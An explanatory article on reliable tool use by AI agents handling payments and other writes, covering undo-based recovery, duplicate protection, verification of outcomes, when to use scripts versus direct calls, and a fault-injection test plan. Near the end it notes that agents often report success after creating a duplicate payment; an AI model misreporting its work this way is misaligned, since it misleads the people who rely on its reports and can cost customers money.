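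*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) relies on undoing completed actions to recover from errors. Its runtime logs every call outside the agent. After an error, it retries if the problem looks temporary, then prompts a model for an alternative tool, and finally undoes the completed actions in reverse order. It finds the tool for undoing each action in the developer's settings or in a proposed MCP annotation. If neither specifies one, it prompts a model to identify one.

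On simulated customer-service tasks, RAC succeeded 97% to 100% of the time, compared with 45% to 90% for an ordinary agent. In a harder task, the agent had to book flights for three people, then cancel the first two bookings because the third always failed. RAC did this in two of three runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in none of three with GPT-5.4, while the ordinary agent never did it with either model.

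If RAC finds no way to undo an action, it treats the action as having no side effects, which is wrong for sending an email. Trofimov and Novikov also point out that RAC has no protection against duplicates, so a retry after a timeout may repeat a payment.

Holding writes is harder with scripts because later lines often need the result of an earlier write. When Atomix holds an email, it returns a notice that the email is queued. A script can't get a real message number from that notice, so the stub has to declare the notice as its return type. A charge can't be held at all if the next line adds up the receipts. Trofimov and Novikov mention holding all of a script's writes until the script succeeds, but they didn't test this.

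The runtime needs to know which actions depend on each other, so that one failure doesn't undo unrelated work. If one of 19 cards is declined, there is no reason to refund the other customers. Only the summary has to wait until the outcomes are clear. But a flight and a hotel for the same trip should succeed or fail together.

Facts can also change during the wait. He and Yu (2026), in *When AI Agents Commit*, describe an order that an agent prepares while a supplier's certificate is valid and submits after it has been revoked. Their prototype rechecks the data, evidence, rules and permissions at the moment of writing and prevents further changes until the write is complete. It stopped every fault in their test set and added about 3 milliseconds per write. For invoices, the simplest version is to check that each one is still unpaid and undisputed immediately before charging it.

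### After the script ends

The runtime should return the list from `settle` even if the script crashes before printing it. It can rebuild the list from the log, where a "started" entry with no result means that the call's outcome is uncertain. It should put the list in a new message after the failed script, as Woo and colleagues' results suggest.

A job can be done wrong even when every call in it succeeds. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that repeated execution can settle perfectly on a wrong result, and recommends checking the outcome itself. For the invoices, a short script can fetch the day's payments and confirm that each approved invoice has exactly one payment of the right amount and that no other invoice has any. If the billing system is slow to update its list of payments, this check has to wait until the list is current.

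The check should also look for changes nobody asked for, such as an emptied cart. Trofimov and Novikov recommend limiting what a recovery may change. They add that the failed script's writes are evidence of what it did, but not permission to change those records again. A runtime could apply this by letting a repaired script charge only the invoices on the approved list.

If two repaired scripts also fail, the agent should switch to direct calls, with fixed limits on tokens and on requests for more tools, because an unlimited fallback was very costly in Rai's experiment. The direct calls must also go through `send_write`. Otherwise, the model might use a new key and repeat a charge that the script had already completed.

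### Choosing between scripts and direct calls

ToolPro chooses between the two with a formula for the time a script saves:

time saved = (*N* − 1) × (*R* + *D*) − *B*

Here *N* is the number of calls, *R* the network delay for one call, *D* the time the model needs to decide on each step, and *B* the time to write, compile and repair the script. In a test with eight calls, step-by-step calling was slightly faster than a script when the network delay was 100 milliseconds or less. With a delay of one to two seconds, scripts took about 17 seconds and step-by-step calling took 22 to 31 seconds.

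The formula assumes one call per pass through the model. If the model can batch its calls, *N* should be the number of passes. The invoice job takes four passes with batched direct calls. If each pass takes two seconds, a script saves at most six seconds, minus the time the model takes to write it. Speed is therefore a weak reason to use a script to charge 20 customers.

Time is also only one consideration. The following rule is a proposal based on the evidence for each kind of task:

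| Task | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Many reads, or calculations on their results | Script |
| A read tool whose results have an unknown shape | One direct call to see a result, then a script |
| The next step depends on what a text means | Direct calls |
| Many writes that are safe to repeat, with results that code can check | Script, through a runtime like the one above |
| Writes that the service can't recognise when repeated | Direct calls, one at a time |
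| An action that needs approval or that nobody can take back | Direct call, after any script has reported its results |
| A job with only two or three short passes | Direct calls |

Direct calls don't settle an uncertain payment, but they let the model stop after one unclear result and ask a person.

### A test plan with injected faults

A developer can test most of this with a simulated billing service that keeps its own record of payments. This version takes the payment and then loses the response:

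```python
async def charge(invoice_id, idempotency_key):
    receipt = ledger.charge_once(idempotency_key, invoice_id)
    if fault == "lost response" and invoice_id == "INV-08":
        raise TimeoutError
    return receipt
```

The model should write its own scripts in these tests, because a prepared script can't reveal how the model repairs its code. Each fault needs an expected result:

| Fault | Expected result |
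|---|---|
| The bank declines the eighth card | The other charges continue, and the report names the invoice |
| The payment succeeds but the response is lost | One payment, with its receipt recovered |
| The payment goes through two minutes late | One payment |
| The sandbox crashes after seven charges | The job resumes without charging those seven again |
| The runtime crashes after a payment but before logging it | One payment, found by a query or a resend |
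| A receipt has no amount | The report asks for a check, and nobody pays twice |
| The invoice list has a renamed field | The job stops before the first charge |
| A lookup returns an error message as ordinary text | The script raises an error instead of reporting "no invoices" |
| The key has expired before the job resumes | The runtime queries the service before sending anything |

The plan should also include jobs in which repeating a write is correct, such as adding a product again after clearing the cart, because a runtime that suppressed every repeat would pass the duplicate tests but fail these jobs. The developer should also plant a known double charge to check that the count includes it.

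The pass condition must come from the service's records, since agents often report success after creating a duplicate. Running the same jobs with direct calls shows whether the script adds any risk. A few clean runs prove little, because even if 3% of runs created duplicates, 100 runs would still show none about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). A billing agent that handles thousands of jobs needs either many more than 100 test runs or a service that rejects duplicate payments.
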